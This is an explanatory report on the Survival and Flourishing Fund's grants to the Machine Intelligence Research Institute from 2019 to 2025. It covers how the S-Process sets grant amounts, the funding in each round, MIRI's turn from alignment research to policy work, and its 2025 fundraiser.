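# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2019

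## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund arrives at a grant amount

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, focused on the danger that AI systems far more capable than people would pose to human survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original aim was to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky came to think that such a system would be dangerous unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. It took its present name in 2013. For years it mainly did mathematical and technical research, but more recently it has moved towards policy and public communication.

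The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for projects that might help humanity and other sentient life survive and flourish in the long term. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who was a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. SFF mainly recommends grants, and a Funder, the donor whose money a round allocates, decides whether to make them. Tallinn is usually the Funder, though SFF itself and the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, have each joined him in a round. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site that keeps a copy of SFF's home page, gives a total of about $152 million since 2019.

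After each round, SFF publishes a table of recommendations. Each line lists the Funder, the organisation, the amount, the charity that receives the money and the purpose, which is nearly always "general support", meaning that the organisation may spend the money on any of its work. The receiving charity can differ from the organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), for example, lists MIRI as the receiving charity for AI Impacts, a separate project that MIRI hosted. Such money is for the hosted project and does not count towards MIRI's own grants.

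### From application to recommendation

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its procedure the S-Process, short for "simulation process". It starts with an application form that stays open all year. Under the 2026 rules, the form is also a request for a Speculation Grant, an early award that a person called a Speculator can approve before the round ends. An application without a Speculation Grant is not guaranteed a place in the round. Panel members can add such an application by hand, but they rarely do, and more than 95% of the applications that past panels evaluated had a Speculation Grant.

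Speculation Grants are newer than the S-Process. SFF started them in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and about $4 million, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025 there were about 40 Speculators with a total of about $20 million. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* explains how their awards fit into a round. If an organisation has already received $Y in Speculation Grants and the round recommends a total of $Z, SFF recommends a further payment of max(0, Z − Y). An organisation with a $40,000 Speculation Grant and a $100,000 recommendation gets $60,000 more. If the recommendation is only $30,000, the organisation keeps its $40,000 and gets nothing further. SFF prints the Speculation Grant in parentheses beside the recommendation, and adding the two figures would normally count the same money twice.

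Speculators also have a reason to guess what the panel will like, because their budgets grow or shrink according to how the panel later values the grants they approved. In SFF's example, a Speculator with $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant, the panel values it highly, and the Speculator's budget ends up at $249,000.

The panel's members, called Recommenders, then review the applications. SFF changes the panel's membership from round to round. Each Recommender must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant. For each applicant they want to fund, they enter a marginal value function, which is their estimate of how much good each further dollar would do. In the second round of 2021, they entered three numbers into the software: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve between those points bends.

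The middle number has a large effect on the grant. Suppose the curve is a straight line that starts at value *v* and falls to zero at *L* dollars, and that when the money runs out the best remaining use of a dollar has value *c*. A Recommender acting alone would fund the applicant up to *L*(1 − *c*/*v*). With *v* at 10 and *c* at 5, an organisation that could use $1 million gets $500,000, while one that could use $200,000 gets $100,000. The Recommender values the first dollar to each equally, so the fivefold difference in grants comes entirely from how much each could spend.

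More money in a round also lowers *c*, which raises grant amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* list about $2 million for the 2019 round and $21 million for the first round of 2023.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described the remaining steps more fully when it announced the results of the second 2023 round. Recommenders discuss their evaluations over several meetings, choosing topics by approval voting (each person votes for as many topics as they like). They revise their functions until the end of the last meeting, when the numbers become final. An algorithm then simulates the Recommenders taking turns, each putting a small sum ($1,000 in the 2021 round) wherever their function shows the most value for the next dollar.

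### A worked example

In a hypothetical round, two Recommenders, A and B, each have $100,000 to allocate in steps of $50,000, and A goes first. The applicants are MIRI and two others, X and Y. The table gives the value each Recommender puts on an applicant's first and second $50,000, followed by the two Recommenders' average.

| Applicant | A, first | A, second | B, first | B, second | Average, first | Average, second |
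|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| X | 7 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |

A values MIRI's first step most, at 9, and picks it. B then picks X's first step, which B values at 8. X now has $50,000, so A values another step for X at only 5, the same as a first step for Y. A values MIRI's second step at 6, so A picks that. B finishes with Y's first step, which B also values at 6. MIRI ends the round with $100,000, and X and Y with $50,000 each.

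Under the averaged schedule, the same $200,000 goes to the four steps with the highest averages: X's first (7.5), Y's first (5.5), and the second steps for X and Y (5 each). MIRI's first step averages 4.5, so MIRI gets nothing, even though it got the most money under turn-taking and nobody's valuations have changed.

SFF explains in its announcements that the S-Process generally favours things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and that the results do not especially represent the group's average opinion. A large grant to MIRI is therefore good evidence that at least one Recommender rated it highly, but weak evidence of what the others thought. A small grant is harder to interpret, because it could come from mild interest from several Recommenders or from one who thought MIRI had little use for more money.

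### What the Funder can change

The example gave A and B equal budgets, but budgets can differ in real rounds. The Funder also has a function for each Recommender, which expresses how much good the Funder expects from letting that person direct another dollar. In the second 2021 round, the Recommender who directed the most money had about twice as much as the one who directed the least. If the invented budgets were $50,000 for A and $150,000 for B, MIRI's grant would drop to $50,000, even if no one's opinion of MIRI changed.

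The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list for other donors of where more money could go, also uses Tallinn's functions. SFF ran them unchanged to simulate another $5 million. The functions didn't extend beyond that amount, so SFF extrapolated for a further $10 million by dividing the money among Recommenders in proportion to the functions for the round.

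After the algorithm finishes, the Funder can still adjust the amounts and make grants that the S-Process did not recommend. For example, before the second 2023 round ended, Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for which the S-Process later recommended $223,000. Practical difficulties can also stop a grant after SFF has announced it. The published figures are therefore recommendations rather than records of payment, though they usually come close to what a Funder pays.

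### Rules that changed between rounds

In the 2019 round, any single Recommender could veto the group's endorsement of a grant. A Funder could still make the grant, but it would be left out of the table. SFF promised to publish all its own grants elsewhere on its site, but made no such promise for Tallinn's. An organisation missing from the table may therefore still have received a grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* shows that SFF was publishing contested recommendations by the first round of 2022. In later tables, an asterisk marks each Recommender who wished to disendorse a grant publicly. Asterisks are rare. The second 2023 round had none, and in 2025 only two organisations had any. MIRI's entries in the 2024 and 2025 tables have none, which is mildly reassuring about the rest of the panel, though a Recommender can think a grant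 worthless without wanting to say so publicly.

SFF made a bigger change in 2024, when it split the panel into tracks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a Main Track of six Recommenders and two other tracks of three each. The Freedom Track is meant to find ways to avoid concentrations of authority and to use AI to support human freedom, and the Fairness Track to find ways that AI could empower the disempowered. Applicants can flag their application for either, but Recommenders in every track may fund any eligible applicant. Because there are twelve Recommenders, up from six in the second 2023 round, an applicant has more chances of finding the one enthusiastic Recommender it needs.

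At the same time, SFF added a thirteenth, simulated member, the Synthetic Mean Recommender. It allocates money according to the average of all the Recommenders' functions, much like the last two columns of the worked example. An organisation's total is the sum of what the three tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender give it. The Synthetic Mean Recommender's allocation is the nearest thing in the public record to a panel average, but it accounted for only about $1.7 million of the $19 million that SFF recommended in 2024, and $3.6 million of $34.3 million in 2025. An organisation can get nothing from it even if the panel saw value in funding that organisation. In the example, MIRI averaged 4.5 but got nothing because X and Y had higher averages.

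SFF warned in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) that Recommenders had crossed track boundaries so much that the distinctions between tracks meant less. Freedom Track Recommenders directed about $14 million that year, compared with an advance estimate of $2 million to $4 million. Money in the Freedom column came from a Freedom Track Recommender, but that is weak evidence that the recipient works on freedom.

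### Matching Pledges

From 2025 an applicant could request some of its money as a Matching Pledge, which the Funder pays only in proportion to outside donations that arrive by a deadline. The applicant chooses the deadline and the rate, from $0.25 to $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar. It also requests a baseline amount to be granted first, as an ordinary grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of an institute that requests a $35,000 baseline and hopes to raise $50,000 at a rate of two to one, which caps the pledge at $100,000. If the round recommends $100,000 in total, the institute gets $35,000 outright and a pledge of $65,000. An organisation that raises too little receives only part of its pledge, so the figure in the table is a maximum.

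Asking for a pledge also raises an applicant's evaluation. The algorithm first calculates what each organisation would receive without matching, and how much value the Recommenders' functions assign to that money. It then estimates the value again with expected outside donations included. The new value divided by the old one is the organisation's "leverage multiplier". The algorithm multiplies every Recommender's function for that organisation by this number, then runs the allocation again.

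In the example of A and B, suppose MIRI had asked for all its money as a one-to-one pledge, everyone expected it to raise the full match, and A valued a third and fourth $50,000 for MIRI at 4 and 2. A valued the original $100,000 at 9 + 6 = 15. Another $100,000 from outside donors raises that value to 21, so the multiplier is 21/15 = 1.4. A's figure for the third $50,000 then rises from 4 to 5.6. If A had one more turn, the money would go to MIRI instead of to X or Y, which A values at 5. B's zeros stay at zero whatever the multiplier, so matching helps only if someone on the panel already sees value in funding MIRI.

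The multiplier credits the pledge with the outside dollars needed to claim it, yet SFF counts donations toward the match even if the donor had already planned them or made them without knowing about the pledge. Some of that money would have arrived anyway, and to that extent the boost is too generous. A 2025 total that includes a pledge is also not directly comparable with earlier totals, because the calculation favoured matching and part of the total depends on other donors.

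### Conflicts of interest

In the second round of 2021, the Recommenders declared their conflicts of interest and voted on them at the first meeting. A Recommender with a conflict could not fund the organisation or join the discussion of it, except to answer questions. How much such a rule affects an applicant's grant depends on which Recommender has the conflict. In the worked example, MIRI would get nothing if A were barred from funding it, but its grant would not change if B were barred.

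The rule matters for MIRI because its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, were both Recommenders on the Main Track in 2025. That year's announcement lists them in that role but includes no rule on conflicts of interest. SFF probably kept its 2021 practice, but the announcement does not confirm this.

Soares and Yudkowsky are also on SFF's public list of Speculators. The published rules for Speculation Grants contain one recusal rule, which applies when a Speculator is also a Recommender. SFF removes that person's values from the calculation that scores their own Speculation Grants, which stops them from increasing their own budget. The rule does not cover a Speculator who approves a grant to their own employer. SFF's tables do not show which Speculator approved each grant, so outsiders cannot check whether this has happened.

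## The rounds from 2019 to 2023

SFF ran ten grant rounds between 2019 and 2023. MIRI received general support in only two of them, both in 2020, for a total of $883,000. Over the same years AI Impacts, which MIRI hosted, received $1,350,000 through MIRI's charity. The Funders included Tallinn, SFF, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Casey and Family Foundation, and Jed McCaleb, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency company Ripple.

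| Round | Funders | General support for MIRI | AI Impacts, through MIRI | Recommenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | SFF | none | none | – |
| 2019, fourth quarter | SFF, Tallinn | none | $100,000 | Six, including Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Andrew Critch, Eric Rogstad and Oliver Habryka |
| 2020, first half | SFF, Tallinn, McCaleb | $340,000 | $60,000 | – |
| 2020, second half | SFF, Tallinn, McCaleb | $543,000 | none | Six, including Habryka and Rogstad |
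| 2021, first half | Tallinn, McCaleb | none | $303,000 | Six, including Ben Hoskin, Katja Grace, Habryka and Adam Marblestone |
| 2021, second half | Tallinn, McCaleb, Casey and Family Foundation | none | none | Six, including Beth Barnes, Habryka and Zvi Mowshowitz |
| 2022, first half | Tallinn | none | none | Five |
| 2022, second half | Tallinn | none | $546,000 | Six, including Nick Hay, Alyssa Vance and Scott Garrabrant |
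| 2023, first half | Tallinn, FLI | none | none | Six, including Olle Häggström, Steve Omohundro and Daniel Kokotajlo |
| 2023, second half | Tallinn, FLI | none | $341,000 | Six |

The two rows with a dash come from the list of grants on SFF's home page, which does not include Recommenders. That list is also incomplete for 2019. For the fourth quarter it has only the grants SFF paid for itself, including $70,000 to AI Impacts. SFF's announcement of that round also listed about $1.1 million from Tallinn, including another $30,000 for AI Impacts. The six third-quarter grants on the list are also all SFF's own. None went to MIRI or AI Impacts, but Tallinn may have made grants that quarter that the list leaves out.

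### Money for AI Impacts

AI Impacts studies how AI may develop and is best known for its surveys of AI researchers. Its grants name MIRI because it relied on MIRI's charity status to apply. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020) was open only to organisations that had charity status or a host that had it.

The Funders clearly treated grants to AI Impacts as distinct from their support for MIRI, since the grants were listed separately. In the first half of 2020, Tallinn gave $280,000 to MIRI and $40,000 to AI Impacts, and McCaleb gave $40,000 to MIRI and $20,000 to AI Impacts.

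MIRI was the receiving charity for grants totaling $2,233,000, about two and a half times what it received for its own work. These grants came from six of the ten rounds, including three after 2020, but only two rounds funded MIRI's own work. The line easiest to misread as support for that work is in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022). The $546,000 grant was all for AI Impacts, but it was almost exactly the size of MIRI's own grant two years earlier.

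In the second round of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $162,000 from FLI and $179,000 from Tallinn for AI Impacts, a total of $341,000. The $179,000 includes a $72,000 Speculation Grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, as a Recommender. AI Impacts received $303,000 in that round. The next panel's conflict-of-interest rule would have barred Grace from funding her own project. If that rule already applied, other Recommenders directed the money.

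### The two grants of 2020

In the first half of 2020, MIRI received $340,000 from all three Funders: $280,000 from Tallinn, $40,000 from McCaleb and $20,000 from SFF. This was the second-largest total in a round of about $1.8 million, behind $430,000 for LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. MIRI received 30% of the money Tallinn gave in the round, more than any other recipient, but only 3% of SFF's.

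That difference probably doesn't mean much, because SFF's money originally came from Tallinn. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that Tallinn had funded. McCaleb's $40,000 therefore seems to be the only part of the $883,000 that didn't originally come from Tallinn.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $543,000 for MIRI in the second half of the year, all from Tallinn. This was about 15% of the round's $3.6 million. Only the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, received more, with $779,000.

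MIRI's own figure is $20,000 higher. Its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) gives the second award as $563,000 and the year's total from SFF as $903,000. That leaves $340,000 for the first half, which matches SFF's list, so the discrepancy is in the second award. Neither organisation has explained it, though Funders could adjust amounts and make grants outside the published table.

In the same post, MIRI reported receiving $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking foundation, and about $1.1 million from everyone else. SFF's rounds supplied about 14% of the donations MIRI reported. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, so SFF's money would have paid for about six weeks of work.

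### The end of MIRI's main research programme

The December 2020 post also contained bad news about research MIRI had been funding. In 2017 MIRI had begun a programme to find new foundations for building AI systems that people could reliably align, meaning give the right goals. Nearly all modern AI relies on gradient descent, which adjusts a system's internal numbers little by little to improve its outputs. MIRI hoped to find a practical alternative that would be much easier to understand.

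Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares was unsure whether it had failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory itself. One reason for giving up was that he thought the work was going too slowly, given how soon very capable AI might arrive. Some staff were leaving, others were trying to rescue parts of the programme, and MIRI had not settled on a replacement for it.

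The panel probably didn't know this when it recommended the $543,000 grant. Applications were due on 5 September 2020, and MIRI published its reassessment on 21 December, in the post that announced the award. Unless MIRI had told the Recommenders privately, they were judging an organisation whose main programme was still officially under way. They also had little to judge it by, because MIRI kept most of this research confidential by default and warned that its published work was unrepresentative. The grant is therefore poor evidence that the panel still had confidence in MIRI after the programme failed.

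MIRI also decided not to hold a fundraiser that winter. It said it had already received strong support that year and wanted to wait until its plans were more solid before making its case to donors. In its summary for LessWrong readers, MIRI (2020) wrote, "Our funding situation is good".

### Rounds without a grant to MIRI

SFF listed no general support for MIRI in either 2019 round or in any of the six rounds from 2021 to 2023. MIRI may not have applied, or may have applied when it had little need for money. The panel may also have turned it down, or, in the early rounds, a Recommender may have vetoed the group's endorsement.

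SFF does not publish the names of unsuccessful applicants. Recommenders may share their own evaluations, but only if they respect the applicants' privacy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, wrote at length about the second 2021 round, in which he was a Recommender. He explained in the comments that he would not name organisations that had gone unfunded or whose names had been hidden by a veto. Even his detailed account therefore doesn't show whether MIRI applied and was turned down.

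MIRI received no grant in the fourth quarter of 2019. It may have missed the round or been turned down, and nothing in the public record favours either explanation. MIRI did need money, as it was running a fundraiser that December with a goal of $1 million to continue expanding a research team that had gained eight people in two years (MIRI, 2019). The panel does not look especially hostile to MIRI, since Critch had once been a research fellow there, and Habryka and Rogstad later sat on the panel that recommended the $543,000.

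A veto is also possible, but Tallinn could still have paid a vetoed grant. If he had done so early in 2020, MIRI should have had more than $340,000 to report for the first part of that year.

**2021.** There is a much stronger case that MIRI did not apply in 2021. It had just told its donors that it would wait for firmer plans before asking them for money, and applying to SFF would have meant making the same case to a panel. The first 2021 round also allocated about $9.8 million, compared with $3.6 million in the previous round. A panel with the same opinion of MIRI as in late 2020 would probably have given it more money from the larger total, so either the panel's opinion had fallen or MIRI did not apply.

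MIRI then became much richer through two gifts of cryptocurrency worth almost $20 million in total, which it announced in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (May 2021). An anonymous investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave $4,378,159 worth of its currency.

MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the larger gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 from 2025. MIRI compared this arrangement to a multi-year grant in its newsletter. The $2.5 million for 2021 and Buterin's gift came to about $6.9 million, which could pay for nearly all of the $6 million to $7.5 million that MIRI had forecast spending that year. MIRI (2020) had also announced an Open Philanthropy grant split over two years, so it had more money coming.

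The gifts probably came too late to affect whether MIRI applied in the first half of 2021. In the rounds before and after that one, applications closed about three months before SFF expected the money to go out, which would put the deadline well before May. The pause in fundraising better explains MIRI's absence from that round, while the gifts better explain its absence from the next.

An outright rejection in the second 2021 round would be a little surprising. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), the notice for that round, described SFF's acceptance rate as relatively high. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi recalled seeing few great opportunities in 2021, so good applicants seem to have been scarcer than money. Still, a Recommender could reasonably have entered a low value for MIRI, which had $20 million in new gifts and no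 settled research plan after the failure of its 2017 programme. That failure also gave MIRI a reason not to apply.

There is less evidence for the four rounds in 2022 and 2023. Under the limit of $2.5 million a year, MIRI could have spent no more than $7.5 million of the anonymous gift by the end of 2023, so it must have had at least $8.1 million of it in reserve. But MIRI could not spend that money yet, and $2.5 million a year would cover only 33% to 42% of a budget the size of the one it forecast for 2021. It would still have needed savings or other donors to cover the rest.

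A shortage of money at SFF does not explain these gaps either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) covers the $21 million round, the largest up to that point, and lists nothing for MIRI or AI Impacts. Later that year, SFF published its results alongside $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own Recommenders and Tallinn as its largest Funder. MIRI is missing from that list as well. The two panels could have turned MIRI down independently, but the record would look the same if MIRI had not been applying for grants anywhere.

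Garrabrant's place on the panel in the second half of 2022 does not help much. MIRI had described him as a senior researcher in 2021. If he was still on its staff and SFF kept its conflict-of-interest rule, he could not have directed money to MIRI even if it had applied, and MIRI would have lost one of its likelier supporters in the decision.

A veto is a weak explanation for 2022 and 2023, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) was publishing contested grants by then. Its *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) already omits the warning about vetoed grants, although Mowshowitz's comment suggests that vetoes still hid some names in that round.

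### Tallinn's giving outside the tables

Tallinn could also have supported MIRI without going through SFF. *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* puts his grants for the year at $4.3 million, mostly through SFF's rounds, while his lines in SFF's two 2020 tables add up to $3.6 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reports a total of $22 million, of which SFF's tables account for about $18.4 million. That leaves roughly $0.7 million in 2020 and $3.6 million in 2021 that SFF's tables do not itemise.

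A separate grant to MIRI would fit within either remainder. A 2020 grant would have to be part of the $1.1 million that MIRI attributed to "other contributors", because MIRI did not list Tallinn separately from SFF. The 2021 remainder could include a grant larger than any MIRI had received through SFF, but MIRI did not mention one when it ranked its largest contributions that May.

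## The 2024 and 2025 awards and MIRI's turn to policy and communication

SFF did not list another grant for MIRI's own work until 2024, four years after the $543,000 recommendation. By then MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced the change in January 2024.

In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon (2024) wrote that MIRI had shifted to policy and communication during 2023. It now wanted major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of careless or malicious hands. Its public communication was mostly meant to help bring about that agreement. MIRI would keep funding some alignment research, but Bourgon expected this to be a lower priority.

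### Why MIRI put policy ahead of research

Bourgon was comparing two plans that both looked likely to fail. In the first, researchers would learn how to align smarter-than-human AI before anyone built it. MIRI thought the field, including MIRI itself, had made little of the progress needed and had little time left. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks.

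In the second plan, governments would agree to stop. MIRI had long considered this less likely than a technical solution, because an agreement would be very hard to reach and enforce. It changed its mind because of the public reaction to AI in 2023. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, majority leader Chuck Schumer began by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

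These events are good evidence that powerful people had become willing to discuss extinction, but much weaker evidence that they would stop AI development. Bourgon was also doubtful, writing that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that MIRI's other options looked worse. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, MIRI's second choice was an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later.

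One dissenter at MIRI argued in a footnote to the post that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. This person wanted technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards, and thought government science advisers and AI companies needed stronger technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. The dissenter also expected more from influencing AI companies than from substantial new regulation as a way to slow AI down over the next one to three years.

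Most commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the change, but one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

### New teams and a book

MIRI spent much of 2024 hiring and training people for its communications and technical governance teams. Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. In a comment under a post by the forum user Roko, a member of the communications team said the shift to policy and communications was a large part of why MIRI had looked quiet in 2024.

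The most visible result was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. It argues that everyone will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. MIRI (2025) reported that the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and that the authors' interviews and appearances had received millions of views. Journalists' reactions were often polarised. Some members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI thought it was too early to judge the overall effect. MIRI gave this account in a fundraising appeal, so it probably emphasised good news.

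The governance team published a draft treaty alongside the book and later expanded it into a draft international agreement. The team also took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, an AI news and analysis channel.

### The awards in 2024 and 2025

The table shows where the money for MIRI came from in each round. It also includes the Eisenstat Research Program, a separate project whose grants partly pass through MIRI.

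| | MIRI, 2024 | MIRI, 2025 | Eisenstat, 2024 | Eisenstat, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $0 | $46,000 | $0 | $251,000 |
| Freedom Track | $54,000 | $1,561,000 | $103,000 | $195,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $0 | $0 | $0 | $147,000 |
| **Total recommended** | **$54,000** | **$1,607,000** | **$103,000** | **$593,000** |
| Speculation Grant within the total | $40,000 | $215,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
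| Matching Pledge within the total | none | $1,392,000 | none | none |

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $54,000 for MIRI, all from the Freedom Track. MIRI already had a $40,000 Speculation Grant, so if that was deducted as usual, the round added only $14,000. The $54,000 would have paid for about three and a half days of MIRI's work that year.

This time MIRI almost certainly applied, because the application form is also the request for a Speculation Grant. An application would also fit its fundraising plans for the year. MIRI (2024) explained in December that it had intended to hold its first formal fundraiser since 2019 because it expected its reserves to fall below two years of spending. It then spent less than expected, about $5.6 million, and its investments did well. With a projected $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, it cancelled the fundraiser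 and told supporters that it did not urgently need money.

MIRI was less sure about later years. It did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research would also pay for communication and policy, so it asked for donations partly to find out. The SFF grant was too small to show how many would. A Recommender could have liked the new strategy and still seen little reason to give more money to an organisation with two years of reserves.

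The 2025 recommendation was about thirty times as large as the 2024 one, though the round as a whole was less than twice as large. The Freedom Track supplied 97% of the recommended amount. In both years, the track consisted of Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and one anonymous member.

The results were public by 17 September 2025, when *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025) broke down the round's money by cause. The book came out that same month, so the Recommenders had probably decided on the amounts before they could see how it sold, though they may have expected it to do well.

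In both 2024 and 2025, the receiving charities for the Eisenstat programme were MIRI and Ashgro, which also receives grants for many other projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund split the 2025 grant equally between them, so MIRI's half was $296,500. Like the grants to AI Impacts, this is not general support for MIRI. Adding the full grant to MIRI's own would make support for MIRI look much broader than it was, because the Main Track's share would rise from $46,000 to $297,000 and the Synthetic Mean Recommender's from nothing to $147,000.

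The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of further funding opportunities after the 2025 round could cause the same confusion. It includes MIRI, but several entries name the charity receiving the money rather than the project, so the MIRI entry could include money for the Eisenstat programme.

### What the 2025 award could pay

SFF's table divides MIRI's $1,607,000 into a $215,000 Speculation Grant and a $1,392,000 Matching Pledge at one to one, with a deadline of 31 December 2025. If the Speculation Grant came without conditions and MIRI raised *D* dollars in eligible outside donations by the deadline, the award would pay:

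$215,000 + min(*D*, $1,392,000)

With $600,000 in donations, MIRI would receive $815,000 from the award. With $2 million it would receive the full $1,607,000, and the last $608,000 of donations would go unmatched.

The split also shows roughly what MIRI had asked for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund deducts any Speculation Grant from the ordinary part of an award first, then deducts any remainder from the pledge. MIRI's Speculation Grant and pledge add up to its whole award, so the deduction left no ordinary money. Its baseline request for ordinary money was therefore at most $215,000, and it must have offered to raise at least $1,392,000 from other donors.

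MIRI also got a boost from the algorithm that favours matching because it asked for so much of its money as a pledge. Some of the rise from $54,000 to $1,607,000 could therefore come from how MIRI structured its request, but it is unclear how much because SFF's announcement does not give the size of each organisation's boost.

### The 2025 fundraiser

MIRI opened its first fundraiser in six years at the start of December 2025. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and end it with $10 million in reserve, down from the $16 million it had projected a year earlier. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, including about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research budget covered most of the governance work and a small amount of technical alignment work.

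Two years of spending at $8 million a year would require $16 million, so MIRI set a target of $6 million to close the gap. It wanted $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million from the match. It also set a stretch target of $10 million, which would let it hire faster and try more projects.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a final total of $1,802,437 from about 350 donors, or 41% of what MIRI had hoped to get from them. With the match included, the fundraiser reached about 57% of its target, but it was still the largest in MIRI's history.

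Many past donors were willing to fund the new strategy, and they gave 62% of the money. The other 38% came from 195 new donors.

MIRI had raised $514,853 before 25 December and received another $1,287,584 from then on, including $582,427 on the last day. It credited donors who had rallied to secure the full match. That is plausible, but American charities often receive a lot in the last days of December because donors want that year's tax deduction, and it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each effect contributed.

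### How MIRI's figure for the match fits SFF's

MIRI promised donors a match on the first $1.6 million, while SFF's table lists a pledge of $1,392,000. MIRI's figure also includes the $215,000 Speculation Grant, which brings the total to $1,607,000 before rounding. MIRI later published two totals for the fundraiser. One is $3,402,437, which uses the rounded match, and the other is $3,409,437, which is $1,607,000 more than the donations.

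It is less clear whether MIRI could have kept the $215,000 without raising anything. MIRI told donors that all $1.6 million depended on matching donations. SFF's summary of the round includes $880,000 in Speculation Grants that depended on matching, but does not name the recipients. The pledges in SFF's table add up to $8.83 million, which is its total without the $880,000, so the table would not show whether a Speculation Grant was conditional.

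MIRI's award was probably conditional, since that would make both organisations' accounts correct. It would then have matched donations dollar for dollar up to $1,607,000, so $600,000 in donations would have brought in $600,000 instead of $815,000.

Under this stricter reading, MIRI needed $1,607,000 in eligible donations to collect everything, and it may have had little to spare. Its first count, in January 2026, was just over $1.6 million. The later total includes cheques, employer matching and other gifts that arrived in early 2026 but that MIRI counted towards December under its accounting rules. SFF counts only money that arrives by the deadline, so some of those gifts may not have qualified. But autumn donations could also count if they arrived after SFF announced the pledge. MIRI reported meeting the matching goal.

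MIRI's *Top Contributors* page, updated in April 2026, credits SFF with a total of $3,372,000. SFF's tables list $2,544,000 in general support for MIRI up to 2025, which is $828,000 less. Grants for hosted projects such as AI Impacts probably explain some of the difference, but the page does not itemise them. It lists $1,631,447 from Tallinn separately, without dates.

### Larger gifts and the 2026 round

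In January 2026, soon after the fundraiser ended, an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to reach its target. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million. Together, these two gifts were about eight times the size of SFF's award. Combined with the fundraiser, they roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, and MIRI said it was in a very strong financial position for the next few years.

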